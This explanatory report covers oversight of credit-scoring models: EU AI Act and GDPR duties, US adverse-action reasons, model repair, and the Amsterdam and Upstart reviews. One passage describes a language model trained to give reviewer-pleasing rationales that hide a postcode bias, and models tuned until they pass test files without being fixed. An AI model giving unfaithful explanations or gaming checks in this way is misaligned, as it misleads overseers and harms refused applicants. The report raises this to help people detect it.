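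The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The text on EUR-Lex requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Act leaves the two companies to decide how much access is enough. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Breaches can now lead to fines. The duty begins in December 2027 for systems like the lender's.

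If, however, the vendor sells a finished system for some other purpose and the lender turns it into a credit system, the lender becomes the provider, and the vendor must supply technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and access for testing. A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender should check for such a clause before adapting the system.

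Lenders elsewhere have only their contracts. If a vendor refuses to give notice of updates or to keep an old version available, the lender can limit what it uses Model B for. For example, it could use Model B only to extract incomes and missed payments from the loan file, which staff can check against the file, and have staff make the recommendation. This would save less time than the lender hoped, but an unannounced update could do less damage.

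### Repairing a model

Suppose religious donations begin to affect Model B's recommendations after a vendor update. The lender can prevent this by having a program delete donations from bank statements before Model B reads them. Other traces of religion may remain, such as an employer's name, and the validator should test for those too.

For Model A, the developers can correct errors in the past loans, remove or redefine an input, or add a constraint. They should choose according to the cause. If the postcode share rose because a faulty feed left debt ratios blank, they should fix the feed, since removing postcode would not restore the missing ratios.

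Training a model to produce explanations that reviewers approve of can improve the explanations without fixing the model's behaviour. In the lender's example, swapping postcodes changed 24 of 200 recommendations, and three of the rationales mentioned the area. If the lender trained Model B until its rationales never mentioned the area, swapping postcodes might still change 24 recommendations. Reviewers would have lost their only three clues, and the model would look better than before. A repair would reduce the number of changed recommendations to about four, which is what chance alone produces.

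The validator should judge a repair by the model's decisions. It should also keep some test files that the developers never see, because otherwise they may adjust the model until it passes on the test files without correcting the general fault. The validator should then rerun the tests for every line of the standard, since a change that makes the model meet one line can make it fail another.

People affected by the faulty model also need a remedy. Because the lender stored the inputs, it can run old applications through the corrected models to find refusals that might now be approvals. A case reviewer should look at those files again, and the lender should invite the applicants to reapply, since their circumstances may have changed.

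### Human oversight and deployer duties in the EU

Annex III of the AI Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives delays in technical standards and guidance as one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

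| Article | What it requires | Applies to credit systems from |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26, deployer duties | The deployer assigns competent overseers, monitors the system, keeps logs and suspends use if there is a risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 86, right to explanation | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 in principle |

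Article 14 also requires AI systems to be designed to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, which fits the evidence on reviewers. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so the lender would have to choose one and use planted cases to test whether overseers meet it.

Article 26, as reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It would be hard to argue that a case reviewer meets this requirement if they have 15 seconds per file or need a manager's permission to override Model B. Deployers must also make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists monitoring among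 the duties, along with informing the relevant parties and suspending the system if there is a risk. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so banks don't need a separate archive.

If the lender puts Model A into service before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply only if the lender later changes the design significantly. Replacing the trees with an additive model would probably count as a significant change. Refitting the same trees to newer loans may not, but the amended Act does not settle the point. This gives lenders an incentive to put off a thorough repair to avoid the new duties, and a validator should watch for it.

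Another amendment could help the lender check whether postcode stands in for religion, which line 4 of the standard forbids. Since July 2026 the Act has allowed providers and deployers, as an exception, to process sensitive data, such as people's religion, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that using other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. They must also restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

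The lender might therefore have a stronger case for collecting applicants' religion for Model A than for Model B. It can test Model B by altering loan files, so it would struggle to show that it needs applicants' real religion. For Model A, it has to know whether members of a religious community live in the postcodes that the model penalizes. Census figures for each district might be enough, but if they are too coarse, the lender has a better case for asking a sample of applicants.

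### The right to an explanation

*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if they significantly affect someone in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It still applies when a case reviewer is involved.

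It is unclear whether loan applicants can use Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended dates, which postpone the sections that classify high-risk systems and set duties for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The lender would be wise to answer requests for explanations now, because it will need the same records later and applicants may already have a similar right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

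The EU Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right to an explanation of automated decisions in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her. The court held that people in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result could be enough.

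That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, which the lender can compute for Model A. An applicant could learn, for example, that a debt ratio of 30% would have brought the estimate below the cut-off, but not whether postcode also mattered.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secret protection. The court ruled that a company must submit the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A lender therefore can't end a dispute by citing its vendor's confidentiality terms.

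The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. A person makes the decision at the lender, but the right may still apply. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender whose reviewers accept nearly every recommendation could have trouble arguing that the model's output was only advice.

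AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR right, partly because it covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. For the lender, the GDPR seems to cover refusals that are in effect automatic, and Article 86 those in which a reviewer takes a real part. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organizations, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. Model B's rationale would often fail that test, because an applicant who disproves the stated reason about debts gains little if the postcode led to the refusal.

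### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer loan must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out vague reasons, such as failing to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies whatever kind of model the lender uses.

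The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the lender needs faithful reasons, not just plausible ones. A lender that copied Model B's rationale into its letters would risk giving the wrong reasons to the applicants whose refusals had a hidden cause.

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either people who only just passed or all applicants. The two methods correspond to different comparison populations for SHAP, and they can produce different reasons for the same person. Under the first, an applicant with an average income may be told about income, because people who only just pass earn more than average. Under the second, the same applicant may be told only about debts.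 Both letters would be lawful, but the lender should choose one method and keep to it, so that a change in its reasons over time reflects a change in the model or the applicants.

A notice covers one refusal and goes to someone who sees no other cases, but taken together the notices are useful for the review. If the share of notices that give length of employment as a reason doubles in a quarter, the validator should find out why.

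### Costs and results from real deployments

Based on the figures above, reading 250 files a month takes about 1,000 hours a year. Fifty planted cases add 17 hours, and three false alarms add three days. The weekly check of Model B requires 26,000 runs a year, plus those for the altered files. Staff time for reading is likely to be the largest cost, and a smaller lender could reduce it by accepting slower detection or relying more on paired tests.

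Amsterdam came close to trying a whole review cycle with a readable model. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The city built an explainable boosting machine called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Tests on past cases showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, so the developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap. When the city ran the model on live applications in 2023, it this time wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project after spending about €500,000.

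The cycle worked in that the city found a fault, attempted a repair, tested again and stopped. The repair had worked on old cases but failed on new ones, which is a strong argument for the last step in the lender's table. But the decisive evidence came from comparing error rates between groups. Amsterdam did not run a second project with an unreadable model, so nobody can tell how much being able to inspect Smart Check helped.

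A longer review took place at Upstart, a US company whose model scores loan applicants for banks. From 2020 to 2024, the law firm Relman Colfax served as an independent monitor under an agreement with civil rights and borrower groups. It tested whether the model's inputs acted as proxies for race and searched for alternative models with smaller gaps between groups. In the end, the monitor and the company disagreed over whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory model if that meant some loss of accuracy. The monitor could publish its findings and make recommendations, but it could not require Upstart to change the model.
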